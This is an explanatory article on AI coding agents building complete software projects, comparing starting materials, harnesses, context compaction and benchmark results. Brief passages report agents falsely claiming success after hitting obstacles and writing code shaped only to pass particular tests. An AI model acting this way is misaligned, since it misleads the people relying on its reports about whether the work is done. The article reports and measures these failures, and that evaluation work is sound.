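# How far AI models can generate complete software projects from minimal starting code

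## What the agent starts with and what counts as a finished project

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads and edits files, runs commands and observes the results until it stops or someone stops it. The best-known tests of these agents involve small changes to existing software, such as fixing a reported bug. As of 2026, people also ask agents to build whole working programs from a written description, a few starter files, or a finished program without its source code. How well agents do depends heavily on what they start with and on what the person reporting the result means by "finished".

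### A small project and its parts

Suppose someone wants a command-line tool called confget that looks up one setting in a configuration file. If the file settings.toml contains the line `port = 8080`, then typing `confget port settings.toml` should print 8080. (TOML is a common plain-text format for settings.) In the programming language Go, the project might look like this:

```
confget/
  main.go            reads the command and prints the answer
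  settings.go        opens the file and finds the setting
  settings_test.go   checks that settings.go works
  go.mod             names the outside library and its version
  README.md          explains installation and use
```

This folder is a repository. It holds the project's code, tests, build instructions and documentation, usually with a history of changes. Confget uses a TOML reader that somebody else published instead of its own. That library is a dependency, and go.mod records which version the project needs.

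To build the project, the Go tools fetch the library, translate the source files into machine code and write one executable file that a user can run. The build fails if a file is missing, if the code calls a function that isn't defined anywhere, or if the recorded version of the library lacks something the code needs.

The test suite is a set of small checks that run all or part of the tool and compare the result with the expected one. One test might confirm that `port` gives 8080. Another might look up a setting that does not exist and check for an error message and a nonzero exit code, the number a program returns to signal failure to whatever started it.

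Even a tool this small requires decisions about how it should behave. If `port` appears twice in the file, for example, confget could print the first value, print the last, or report an error. A large project requires thousands of such decisions, and the kinds of starting material differ mainly in how many they leave to the agent.

### The agent loop and the harness

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described how OpenAI's coding agent works through a task. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to run a command or change a file. The software carries out each tool call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these cycles.

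A worked example in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* starts from a request to fix the failing tests for one file. The agent runs the test suite and gets three failures. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, runs the tests again and sees all three pass. It then responds in plain text with no tool call, which ends the loop.

A run normally ends when the model stops calling tools, whatever state the project is in. In the software kit that Anthropic documents, the label "success" means only that the loop finished without an error and without reaching a cap on turns or spending, so a project that does not build could still carry it. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) describes a failure this can lead to, in which an agent meets an obstacle and falsely reports success. De Macedo considers instructing the model to be honest the weakest available control,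 and recommends using ordinary code to compare the agent's claim with the actual state of the files.

That surrounding software is the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines it as everything in an agent except the model. The paper identifies seven parts, based on the source code of eleven systems: the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, memory and context handling, safety controls, coordination of several agents, and ways to add features. Harnesses vary greatly in size. Mini-SWE-agent, which researchers often use as a baseline, has about 100 lines of Python and gives the model one tool, a command shell. Anthropic's Claude Code provides 43 tools.

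de Macedo sets a stricter standard. For him a harness must have a loop, tools, at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience, and active management of what enters and leaves the model's view. According to Barbaste and colleagues, mini-SWE-agent simply keeps its whole history, which would seem to fail the last condition, though they count it as a harness all the same. On a short repair the difference hardly matters. On a build that runs for hours, the history may outgrow what the model can take in.

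The harness also changes more often than the model does. As *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out, an update can alter which tools are available, how the agent manages context or how the loop terminates while the model stays exactly the same. A result therefore belongs to a model and a harness together, at particular versions. (Testers also use "harness" for the software that scores an agent's work afterwards, which is a separate thing.)

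### The context limit and compaction

Developers measure a model's context limit, the amount of text it can handle at once, in tokens, which are short pieces of text that are often parts of words. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model in October 2026, has a limit of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output, according to OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra*.

That is a lot of room for confget but less for a larger project. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 open-source programs as tasks for agents. The median program has 8,635 lines of code, which would take up under 90,000 tokens if each line takes ten, a rough guess. The largest has 2.7 million lines, or about 27 million tokens at the same rate. Besides the code, the conversation keeps every file the agent reads, every command it issues and every page of test output. Anthropic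 notes that one verbose command can use thousands of tokens.

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how models gradually recall details less accurately as the context grows, even before they reach the context limit. The decline is gentler in some models than in others.

The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary so that the model can continue. The harness described in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) measures the accumulated text after each tool result and triggers compaction once the text passes a threshold. In Claude Code, the model writes the summary. According to Anthropic, the model keeps architectural decisions and unresolved bugs, drops redundant tool output, and continues from the summary and the five files it accessed most recently. Codex substitutes a shorter list of items. Bolin describes one of these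 items as opaque and encrypted, so a person inspecting the session cannot read everything the model retained.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may disappear when the session is compressed. This matters for a whole-project build because the earliest text is often the specification. For example, the model could drop a sentence about duplicate settings because it seems unimportant at the time, though the agent needs it some hours later to write that part of confget.

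Keeping instructions and specifications in files makes them available throughout a project. Claude Code reloads a file of standing instructions, CLAUDE.md, with every request. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents build repositories from an empty folder, gives the agent the locations of the specification files instead of pasting their contents into the prompt. The agent can reread the files later, but this helps only if it does so.

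### Kinds of starting material

Starting material means everything the agent receives before it writes code. The table gives the typical case of each of the five recurring kinds. Commit0, in the second row, is a benchmark in which agents rebuild Python libraries from skeleton files, whose functions have names but no working code.

| Starting material | Already decided for the agent | Left to the agent | Example |
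|---|---|---|---|
| Empty folder with a specification | Required behaviour; often also the public names, the language and the build command | Architecture, algorithms, organisation of the code | Zero2Repo |
| Skeleton with fixed function names | The division into functions, and what each one takes and returns | The code inside the functions | Commit0 |
| Reference program with documentation | Behaviour, including the text of error messages | Language, architecture, build, and which behaviour to investigate | ProgramBench |
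| Small working codebase (a seed codebase) | Language, build, dependencies and style, mostly by example | Design of the new parts, and how much of the old structure to keep | Growing confget into a settings server |
| Complete codebase to be rewritten | Features and behaviour; usually the new language or design as well | How to reproduce the behaviour in the new form, and which old quirks to preserve | Moving confget from Go to Rust |

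These starting points settle different things, so they can't be ranked by how much they help. A skeleton settles a project's structure but may leave its behaviour vague. A reference program is an existing program that the agent may run but not read. Its behaviour defines the correct output, but it may leave the structure open. An agent rebuilding confget this way could run the original on a file with two `port` lines and see what happens. An agent working from a specification would have to find the relevant sentence or guess.

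In ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues give the agent a compiled program, along with usage documentation so that it knows which commands exist. They set the file's permissions so that the agent can run the program but not disassemble it. They call the program an "opaque oracle" because the agent can run it to check any behaviour, but finds out only about the behaviours it thinks to test.

An agent that starts with an "empty folder" can also be given a lot to work with. In Zero2Repo, the compilers and libraries it needs are already installed. It also gets a specification, which language models wrote after reading the code, documentation and tests of a finished open-source project. The specification covers normal operation, boundary conditions and failure cases for each feature. Someone with a new idea for a program has no such document, because nobody has run into the boundary cases yet. Yang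 and colleagues, the Zero2Repo team, point out that NL2Repo-Bench also starts with a specification and an empty workspace, but its graders restore the original project's packaging files before scoring, so the agent's own packaging never has to work.

When an agent repairs one bug in a mature repository, the architecture, dependencies, packaging and build already exist, and the agent needs to understand them only well enough to make a local change. A successful repair shows very little about whether the agent could have chosen them itself and made them work together.

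### Four senses of "complete"

In the weakest sense, a project is finished when it builds, meaning the compiler accepts the code and produces an executable. A successful build rules out missing files and mismatched names, but it doesn't show that the program does anything useful. For example, a version of confget that prints 8080 whatever the user types would still build.

Known tests are those the agent can read or run while it works, including any it wrote itself. They are extremely useful during the build, since a failing test gives the agent something specific to correct. They are less useful as evidence that the project is finished, because the agent may have shaped the code around the particular cases in the tests. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, both can also contain the same misreading of the specification.

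Hidden tests are checks that score the finished project and that the agent never sees while working. They make it much harder to pass without meeting the underlying requirement. Yang and colleagues give an example from Tomlparse, a Zero2Repo task that involves a TOML reader like the one confget uses. The specification requires that users can supply their own method for converting decimal numbers. The hidden test supplies an exact decimal type and checks that 0.1 comes out as exactly 0.1. Computers ordinarily store 0.1 as a close binary approximation, so a TOML reader that converts the number the ordinary way before applying the user's method returns a slightly wrong value. An agent that had tried only ordinary numbers would not notice the error.

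A hidden test is fair only if the agent can find out what it requires. A test that calls a function by name fails if the agent chose another name, so Zero2Repo supplies an interface contract listing the names, arguments and error types that the tests rely on. ProgramBench avoids this problem by testing only what a user could observe, such as printed output and exit codes, which the agent can check by running the reference program.

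A full pass means that every hidden test succeeds. The median ProgramBench task has 770 tests, so a project that passes 95% of them still fails about 38. Those failures might concern one obscure option, or they might all stem from a flaw in something every user needs. Yang and colleagues caution that the percentage of tests passed does not reliably track the percentage of working functionality. Even a full pass does not prove that a program is correct, because any finite set of tests covers only some of the inputs it could receive.

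In the last sense, a project is finished when other people can use and change it. Someone who did not build confget should be able to install it on a clean machine by following the README, and a programmer new to the code should be able to add a second file format without breaking the first. Tests of behaviour reveal little about this, because a program written as one enormous function can pass them all. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that code that works correctly may still be of poor quality or insecure.

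Meeting a higher one of these four standards does not always mean meeting the lower ones. Zero2Repo scores a project by copying the agent's folder, including anything the agent has already compiled, into a fresh environment and running the hidden tests there without repeating the build. A project could therefore in principle earn a full pass even if its build instructions fail for the next person who tries them. ProgramBench requires the agent to submit a script that compiles the program from source, so a full pass there does include a working build.

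## Choosing the starting material

In published comparisons that keep the model fixed, changing the agent's starting material has raised scores by 2 to 58 percentage points. The smallest gain could be chance, and the largest came from giving a small model a detailed outline. Tests and code-like outlines of the program produced the largest gains, while design documents in prose helped less. Like Zero2Repo, nearly all of these experiments favour the agent by deriving the starting material from an existing program.

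### A requirements document with and without tests

In *NL2Repo-Bench*, Ding, Long and colleagues (2025) asked agents to rebuild 104 open-source Python libraries. Each agent started in an empty workspace with one requirements document and worked without human help or a step limit. The team then ran the original library's own tests on the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working in Claude Code, passed 40.2% of the tests on average and passed every test for 3 libraries. No model did so for more than 5. These scores date from December 2025, and newer models have exceeded them.

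The agent started with an empty workspace and a document averaging about 18,800 tokens. The instructions for the document's writers required a complete directory layout, the outside libraries needed, and the name, arguments and location of every class and function. Ding and colleagues describe the task as having no scaffolding or signatures (a signature is a function's name together with what it takes and returns). This is true only of the folder, so the agent had less to design than the description suggests.

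In a second run with the same model and harness, they also gave the agent all the tests:

| Size of the original library | Libraries | Average score, document only | Average score, with tests | Full passes, document only | Full passes, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,500 lines | 26 | 51.8% | 73.2% | 1 | 9 |
| 1,500 to 4,000 lines | 46 | 44.5% | 67.5% | 1 | 7 |
| 4,000 lines or more | 32 | 25.1% | 35.6% | 1 | 2 |
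| All | 104 | 40.2% | 59.4% | 3 | 18 |

Without seeing the tests, the same model scored between 39.2% and 40.2% in three harnesses. On these tasks, revealing the tests affected the score far more than changing the harness did.

A test can settle details that a prose specification usually leaves open. Suppose the specification for confget, the small settings tool from the previous section, requires an error when a setting does not exist. The agent still has to choose the error's wording, the exit code, and whether to print anything on the normal output. A test that expects exit code 2 and no normal output settles the last two. Ding and colleagues found that many failures came from code that did not match the tests because it had the wrong signature or lacked an attribute they used. Others came from badly arranged packages whose parts could not import one another.

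Tests also give the agent a reason to continue. GPT-5 stopped to wait for a user in 84.5% of the tasks, and one Qwen model declared 49.0% of its tasks finished within 100 turns. A visible failing test shows the agent that its work isn't finished. The experiment doesn't separate this benefit from that of the extra information tests give about how the software should behave.

The agent could see and run the same tests that scored it, so I would read the 59.4% as an upper estimate of what this model could do with full information. Even with that advantage, it still failed nearly two thirds of the tests on average for the large libraries.

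*RepoZero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that tests help with cases the agent has not seen. Agents had to reproduce the behaviour of Python libraries in JavaScript from a description of their functions and four example tests. In one experiment, a second agent wrote more tests, ran the original library to get the correct outputs, and returned any failures to the coding agent. After two rounds, the share of tasks that DeepSeek V3.1 passed, as scored by hidden tests, rose from 26.1% to 42.9% in one harness and from 43.8% to 52.1% in another. Some of this gain may come from the extra rounds of work, since there was no run with the same number of rounds and no new tests. The harness also mattered much more here than in NL2Repo-Bench.

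Some RepoZero projects failed even the four tests printed in the prompt, so supplying tests is not enough. The instructions or the harness should also make the agent run them before it stops.

### Completing a project or creating one

*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents on 20 problems from an online judge, a site that compiles students' programs and runs tests on them. In 15 problems the agent completed a partial codebase, and in the other 5 it created the whole project. Tests make up 80 points of the 100-point final score, and a code review makes up the other 20.

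| Agent and model (February 2026) | Completing a partial codebase | Creating a project |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 79.8 | 72.0 |
| Cursor with GPT-5 | 71.9 | 71.7 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.1 | 59.3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 75.7 | 47.3 |
| GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.5 | 45.4 |

All 16 combinations of agent and model scored lower on creation, averaging about 56 compared with about 68 in the other column. Newer models have overtaken the ones tested here, so the gap between the columns matters more than the scores themselves.

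The two sets contain different problems, and nobody matched them for difficulty. Lu and colleagues label a problem "easy" if it comes with starting code and "hard" if it doesn't. The median human solution has about 2,100 lines for a creation problem and about 160 for a completion problem, and one completion problem only asks for the sum of two numbers. Students' average scores on the two sets are close, though, at roughly 45 for creation and 48 for completion. Agents' lower scores on creation problems could come from the missing code, the larger amount of work, or the particular five problems. Isolating the effect of the starting code would require giving agents the same problems with and without it.

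ProjDevBench's overall acceptance rate of 27.38% is the share of submissions that the judge accepted (484 of 1,768), not the share of projects that agents completed. Agents could submit between 2 and 18 times per problem, so one that failed three times and succeeded on the fourth would have finished its project with an acceptance rate of 25%.

Existing code also creates requirements that agents can fail to meet. In one problem, agents left their own test program in the submitted file, where it clashed with the judge's program and stopped the build. In another, they made an incorrect assumption about stored data despite a warning in the README. Several combinations scored higher for code review when they created a project than when they completed one. Lu and colleagues suggest this may be because fitting into an existing structure is difficult.

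### Skeletons and fixed interfaces

Researchers have given agents skeletons as a starting point since at least 2024, when Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, in *Commit0*, removed the core code from Python libraries and asked agents to restore it. Each agent received a specification of 10,000 to 300,000 tokens, the source files to fill in, and the tests, which it could run as it worked and which also determined its score. Agents of that period passed some of the tests but could not rebuild complete libraries, and newer models have surpassed those results. As *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) points out, Commit0 treats the requirements document as fixed, so its scores do not show which parts of the instructions helped.

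*SWE-AGI* (2026) applies the idea to software that follows public standards, in tasks of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 lines of code. The agent writes in MoonBit, a new programming language whose `declare` keyword fixes the public functions, their types and the boundaries between modules before any working code exists. There is little MoonBit code for models to train on, which makes it harder for an agent to succeed by remembering an existing solution. The agent can run a public set of tests, but its score also depends on a private set.

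The best controlled comparison of these kinds of starting material is recent. Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2026), in *Skeleton Coding*, took finished programs and derived several specifications from each. Some described only behaviour, either in prose or as tests. Others described structure, as a prose design document or as function stubs, which are signatures with comments and no working code. The most detailed versions added contracts, which state what must hold before a function runs and what it guarantees afterwards, and rules for the program as a whole. For confget, one stub with a contract might be:

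```go
// Lookup returns the value of key in the file at path.
// If key appears twice, it returns an error and no value.
func Lookup(path, key string) (string, error)
```

Four 2026 models then rebuilt the programs without access to the originals. Structural specifications raised the average pass rate from 71.7% with the task description alone to 89.2% on the SlopCodeBench benchmark, and from 29.0% to 74.2% on SDDBench. Specifications of behaviour alone added at most 9.4 points. Structure helped even on ProgramBench, where the agent can run the original program to check any behaviour. Stubs with contracts raised the pass rate there from 64.0% to 70.9%.

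Golatkar and colleagues explain this with a mathematical argument about how many tests it takes to single out a correct program. Suppose a structure allows 2<sup>d</sup> programs that behave differently, only one of which is right. Being certain which one is right takes 2<sup>d</sup> − 1 tests if each test rules out only one wrong program, but only d tests if each rules out half of the remaining programs. With d = 10, that is 1,023 tests against 10. They prove that the number of tests needed can differ by this much between two structures for the same task, even when both allow the same number of programs.

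NumPy, a Python library for arrays of numbers, is a practical example. Its rules for selecting parts of an array have many edge cases, but most follow from the decision to treat an array as a view of a block of memory, read at regular intervals. An agent that chooses this design gets many of the cases right without a test for each, while one that chooses another design may need those tests. The user can't know in advance whether the tests will be needed, because the agent picks the design.

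A second result concerns errors that later stages hide. If a program has n stages, and each combines one input bit with one bit from the stage before, then each stage has four possible input combinations, and 4n tests of the separate stages determine the whole program. Tests of the final output alone may need to cover all 2<sup>n</sup> inputs. For 20 stages, that is 80 tests compared with about a million. Both results rest on specially constructed cases and don't show how often real software behaves this way, so I put more weight on the experiments.

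The skeletons in these experiments came from finished, working programs, so the results measure only the value of knowing a good structure. Someone designing a new program might choose a poor one, and Golatkar and colleagues' analysis implies that this can do harm. Before any tests are used, a skeleton helps only if agents succeed more often with it than with the structures they would have picked themselves.

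More detail isn't always better either. When the team added correct but excessively detailed contracts, pass rates fell, especially for smaller models. But a suitable skeleton raised the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's score on SDDBench from 21.1% to 79.5%. This was within about 8 points of the larger GPT-5.6 Sol's best result, at roughly one twenty-sixth of the implementation cost. That cost covers only the tokens used by the model writing the program, not the work of preparing the skeleton.

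In the same study, longer prose architecture documents raised the average pass rate on SDDBench from 40.1% to 52.8%, which was still below the best code-like specification, and made the input several times longer. *The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) found an even smaller effect on 29 Commit0 libraries. Every agent had a statement of the library's purpose, a list of the names that the tests import, and 30% of the tests. Adding requirements and architecture documents raised the pass rate on the remaining tests from 33.7% to 35.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

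The documents did change how the agents organised their code. Sas and colleagues scored how closely the agents' modules matched the original's, with 1 being a perfect match, and excluded modules that the list of names had already revealed. The score rose from 0.54 to 0.63 with the documents. This is useful to someone who wants a particular architecture, even if no more tests pass.

Design documents may still help with correctness. The agent already had tests and interface names, and 69% of the runs reached the 1,000-step limit. Language models wrote the documents from a map of the original program's dependencies and a few project files, and another model rated their accuracy middling to poor. A careful document by the program's designer might do better.

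### Starting from reusable components

A person can supply working components instead of an outline. In *Large-Scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives*, Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026) built a library of 1,424 components, most of them extracted from existing projects. The median component has 214 lines of code in two files and comes with nine tests. For each new project, the system finds relevant components, and a language model rewrites each one to fit and reruns its tests.

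Their benchmark has 522 Python packages to rebuild. A score of 0 means that the agent did no better than an empty package, and 1 means that it matched the original's test results. The following runs all used GPT-5.6-terra, with the same procedure for finding and repairing failures:

| Use of existing components | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.347 |
| Inserted unchanged | 0.343 |
| Shown to the agent as reading material | 0.354 |
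| Edited by a general-purpose editing step | 0.409 |
| Adapted one by one, with their own tests | 0.513 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from adapting the components to the project. Having good code available did almost nothing by itself, and on larger projects unchanged components lowered the score. Extra spending does not explain the result, because a simpler agent without components scored 0.344 when given enough extra attempts to cost $2.07 per task, about the same as the full system's $2.08.

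Part of the gain arose because some components came from the projects the agents were rebuilding. Without those components, the score fell to 0.474. A separate library with no such overlap still improved on the simpler agent by 0.135, compared with 0.195 for the original library. The tests that produced the score were also part of the specification, as in the NL2Repo-Bench run with revealed tests. Two reviewers checked samples for code written just to satisfy particular tests and found it in 4.2% of the projects built with components and 7.5% of those built without.

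### What to add, and what it costs

| Added item | What it buys | What it costs to prepare | Decisions taken from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of public names and types | Code that other programs, and hidden tests, can call | Someone must settle the public design first | Names, arguments, error types |
| Tests the agent can run | Exact behaviour in the covered cases, and a warning against stopping early | A correct answer for every case; these tests no longer give independent evidence | Behaviour in those cases |
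| Skeleton with short contracts | The largest measured gains, and good results from cheaper models | Someone must design the program, and keep the skeleton current | Architecture and division into functions |
| Prose design document | A module layout closer to the intended one; uncertain gains in correctness | Writing and checking, plus a longer prompt | Main modules and their roles |
| Partial codebase | A build and examples to follow; no matched measurement of the gain | The code must be sound, with clear limits on what the agent may change | Usually language, build and dependencies |
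| Reusable components | Tested parts, with the largest relative gains on big projects | A searchable library, and adaptation for each project | Much of the internal design of those parts |

For a new project, the list of public names and a modest set of tests seem the best things to prepare first. The tests should concentrate on cases where a reasonable programmer might guess wrong, such as the duplicate `port` lines in confget. Some tests are worth holding back from the agent as an independent check, as Sas and colleagues did with 70% of theirs.

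Whether to add a skeleton depends on how much the owner knows. A developer who has built similar programs can probably write a short one that improves the result, and may save money by handing the rest to a smaller model. Someone with no strong view about the architecture would do better to leave it open, or to ask the agent for a skeleton and review it before the agent writes the rest, since a few pages of signatures are much easier to correct than several thousand lines of finished code.

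## Mapping and documenting the repository for the agent

An agent can see only part of a large project at once, so it needs help finding the rest. This help can be a map that software builds from the code, or documents that people or agents write about the project. In a 2025 experiment, a graph of a project's functions and files cut the number of steps an agent needed to find code by roughly a third to a half. In 2026 trials, instruction files changed how agents worked but did not clearly make them more successful.

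### How software builds a map

A million-line project is roughly ten times too long for GPT-6 Astra's context. The agent can search the files for a word, but it has to know which word to look for. Suppose confget, the small settings tool from the earlier sections, already has a function that turns errors into exit codes. An agent that doesn't know about the function may write a second one that returns different codes.

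A repository map reduces this risk by listing the files and main functions without the code inside them. Aider, a coding tool that runs in a terminal, sends a map to the model with every request for a change. Its developers explained the method in *Building a better repository map with tree sitter* (2023):

1. **Parse the files.** A parser called tree-sitter turns each source file into a tree that follows the grammar of its programming language. From the tree, Aider extracts definitions, such as functions and classes, and references, which are the places that use them.
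2. **Form a graph.** Each file becomes a node. According to OpenOxide's *Repo Mapping*, a walkthrough of Aider's code, an arrow runs from a file that uses a name to the file that defines it.
3. **Rank the files.** Aider runs PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by their incoming links. A file scores highly if many others depend on it, especially if those files score highly themselves.
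4. **Print the top entries.** Aider prints the most important definitions that fit within a token budget, by default 1,000 tokens. As Aider's *Repository map* explains, the map can grow well beyond this when the user has not yet chosen any files to work on.

Suppose confget has grown to five files and now also reads settings in JSON. PageRank models a reader who opens one of the files at random. By default in NetworkX, the Python library that Aider uses for its graph, the reader has an 85% chance of following a reference from the current file and a 15% chance of jumping to a random file. If a file has no references to follow, the reader always jumps. Each file's score is the share of time the reader spends there.

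| File | Uses definitions from | Files that use it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| errors.go | none | 4 | 0.446 |
| settings.go | toml.go, json.go, errors.go | 1 | 0.151 |
| toml.go | errors.go | 1 | 0.149 |
| json.go | errors.go | 1 | 0.149 |
| main.go | settings.go, errors.go | 0 | 0.106 |

Random jumps give every file a score of 0.106. Main.go references two files, so half of the score it passes on goes to settings.go. This adds 0.85 × 0.106 / 2, or 0.045, bringing settings.go to 0.151.

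If the budget is 80 tokens, and the entries for errors.go and settings.go take 40 and 30, the map might be:

```
errors.go:
  var ErrNotFound = errors.New("setting not found")
  func ExitCode(err error) int
settings.go:
  func Lookup(path, key string) (string, error)
```

This would stop the agent from writing a second exit-code function. But the map omits main.go, where the program starts, because no other file uses it. Someone adding a new command-line option would need that file most.

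Aider partly corrects for this by adjusting the ranking to the request. If the user mentions a name such as `Lookup`, Aider multiplies the weight of references to it by ten, which would raise settings.go from 0.151 to 0.179 in this example. Because main.go has no incoming references to strengthen, the user would have to add it to the conversation, and Aider would then send the whole file.

Matching by name can also connect the wrong files. The repo-mapper library, which has the same four stages, links files through the names they share. In Aider's sample map, two classes in different files each have a method called `run`, and the name alone doesn't show which one a third file uses.

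### Planning the graph before the code exists

A graph can also serve as a plan for unwritten code. *RPG* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Repository Planning Graph, developed at Microsoft, and ZeroRepo, a system that builds a project from such a graph.

ZeroRepo first chooses what the program should do. It searches a catalogue of 1.5 million software capabilities for ones that fit the user's request. It also searches parts of the catalogue it has not yet visited, which may contain useful but less obvious capabilities. A language model filters the candidates, and the search runs for 30 rounds.

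The model then groups the chosen functions into modules. In a machine-learning library, for instance, it might move a function that measures cluster quality from the clustering module to an evaluation module. Each module gets a folder, and related functions share a file. The graph also records what data passes between modules and the order of the files within each module. The system decides on the individual functions and classes only after these steps.

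ZeroRepo writes the code in dependency order. For confget, it would write errors.go first, then toml.go and json.go, then settings.go, and finally main.go. For each function, it writes tests from the plan, writes the code, and tries up to eight times to fix any failures. It keeps only functions that pass all their tests, so later code should have working parts to build on.

Luo and colleagues tested the system on six Python projects: scikit-learn, pandas, sympy, statsmodels, requests and django. Agents received a general description of each project under a disguised name. The team then used 1,052 tasks based on the original projects' tests to check whether the new code worked. These are averages per project, with the models of 2025:

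| System and model | Functional categories covered | Tests passed | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroRepo with o3-mini | 81.5% | 69.7% | 23,977 |
| ZeroRepo with Qwen3-Coder | 75.1% | 57.3% | 36,941 |
| Claude Code with Claude 4 Sonnet | 54.2% | 33.9% | 10,587 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.0% | 14.5% | 1,485 |
| Codex CLI with o3-pro | 28.4% | 11.0% | 612 |
| Original projects | not applicable | 81.0% | 97,820 |

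ZeroRepo achieved its best coverage and test results with o3-mini, but the nearly 36,000 lines of code reported alongside them in the paper's abstract were generated with Qwen3-Coder. With o3-mini, ZeroRepo wrote about 2.3 times as much code as Claude Code.

Coverage is a lenient measure because a single matching function counts as covering a whole category. The test score also depends on a language model, which finds the relevant function in the new project and adapts the original test to it. Even the original projects pass only 81.0% of the tests under this procedure, so some of the failures probably come from the scoring. The gap remained large when people repeated the evaluation, with ZeroRepo scoring 62.0% and Claude Code 33.0%.

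Extra work may explain part of ZeroRepo's lead. Every system had 30 rounds, but ZeroRepo could also make many debugging attempts on each function. The better model does not explain the lead, since four other systems also ran with o3-mini and none covered more than 22.0% of the categories or passed more than 6.0% of the tests. The catalogue of capabilities doesn't explain most of it either. On the disguised scikit-learn, ZeroRepo covered 87.2% of the categories without the catalogue and 95.7% with it, compared with 59.6% for Claude Code.

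The graph remains useful as a map once the code exists. On the same project, an agent debugging with the graph took an average of 5.8 steps to find the right code, compared with 8.5 without it. When testing how parts worked together, the agent took 6.2 steps with the graph and 13.3 without it.

Newer systems also plan around dependencies. Jin and colleagues built a system that adapts reusable components. It lists the capabilities a project requires and records which ones depend on which. If rewriting one component changes a function's signature, the system passes the new requirement to the components that use it. However, project size is still a serious obstacle for 2026 models. When GPT-5.6-terra built projects from scratch, it scored 0.525 in the easiest of five difficulty bands and 0.129 in the hardest, which has the largest projects. On Jin and colleagues' scale, a score of 1 matches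 the original project.

### Instruction files, plans and notes

A dependency graph can show that main.go calls `Lookup`, but it can't show why a duplicate setting should cause an error. For that the agent needs written guidance, which usually takes one of these forms:

- An **instruction file**, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contains build and test commands, coding conventions and often an overview of the project.
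- A **plan** lists the steps in a piece of work and which of them remain.
- A **decision record** gives the reason for a choice. For confget, it might explain that silently printing the first `port` could hide a mistake in the file.
- **Progress notes** record what the agent has finished, what it tried, and what still fails.

These documents also let several agents work from the same information, and they may later help an investigator work out how the project developed.

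Instruction files are by far the best studied of the four. More than 60,000 public repositories have one, according to the AGENTS.md website. The main trials compare agents with and without such a file, so they don't show whether plans and progress notes help.

### Do instruction files help?

The largest of these trials, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), found no clear gain in success. It tested four agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of bug-fixing problems, and on 138 newer tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written instruction files. The agents attempted the tasks without an instruction file and with a model-generated one. On the 138 newer tasks, they also tried the developers' own files.

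Generated files lowered the share of solved tasks by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite and by 2 points on the newer tasks, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. All three differences could easily be due to chance, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files also raised the cost of the runs by 20% and 23% on the two sets.

The files affected how the agents worked. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which helps explain the higher cost.

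The repository overviews did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner. GPT-5.1 Mini took longer because it searched for and reread the instruction file, which was already in its context. Luo and colleagues' graph did shorten searches, perhaps because the agent could look up a function in it and follow the dependencies. A prose overview often just lists folders that the agent could list itself. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so this explanation is only a guess.

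*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that such files can save time. The researchers had Codex recreate 124 small pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) with and without the project's AGENTS.md. The file cut the median running time from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds and the median output from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. Median total tokens hardly changed, because most of the total is text the model reads. The researchers checked a sample of 50 tasks for empty or irrelevant changes but did not test whether the code was correct.

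*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared three arrangements in a smaller experiment: no guidance, the whole AGENTS.md in every prompt, and a set of pages the agent could open when needed. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of runs respectively, and Codex with GPT-5.5 in 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Its results are consistent with those of the larger trial.

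Khatri also looked at runs that had failed only a few tests and found that they mostly involved design mistakes or bugs that no fact in the instruction file would have prevented. But one project's file did include a useful warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With that warning in the prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per run instead of 3.67 and finished about 23% sooner. This result covers only five tasks, but such a warning is worth writing down because an agent can otherwise learn it only by wasting 20 minutes.

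These trials involved changes to existing projects, where the agent can learn a lot from the code. In a build from an empty folder, the file may be the agent's only source of information. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* tested this with five small Python libraries. For each library, models wrote AGENTS.md files from the original code, covering every combination of five kinds of content, and then rebuilt the library from each file alone. About 98% of GPT-5.4's versions compiled, but only 13% passed all the original tests. No version by Gemma 4, a smaller model, passed them all.

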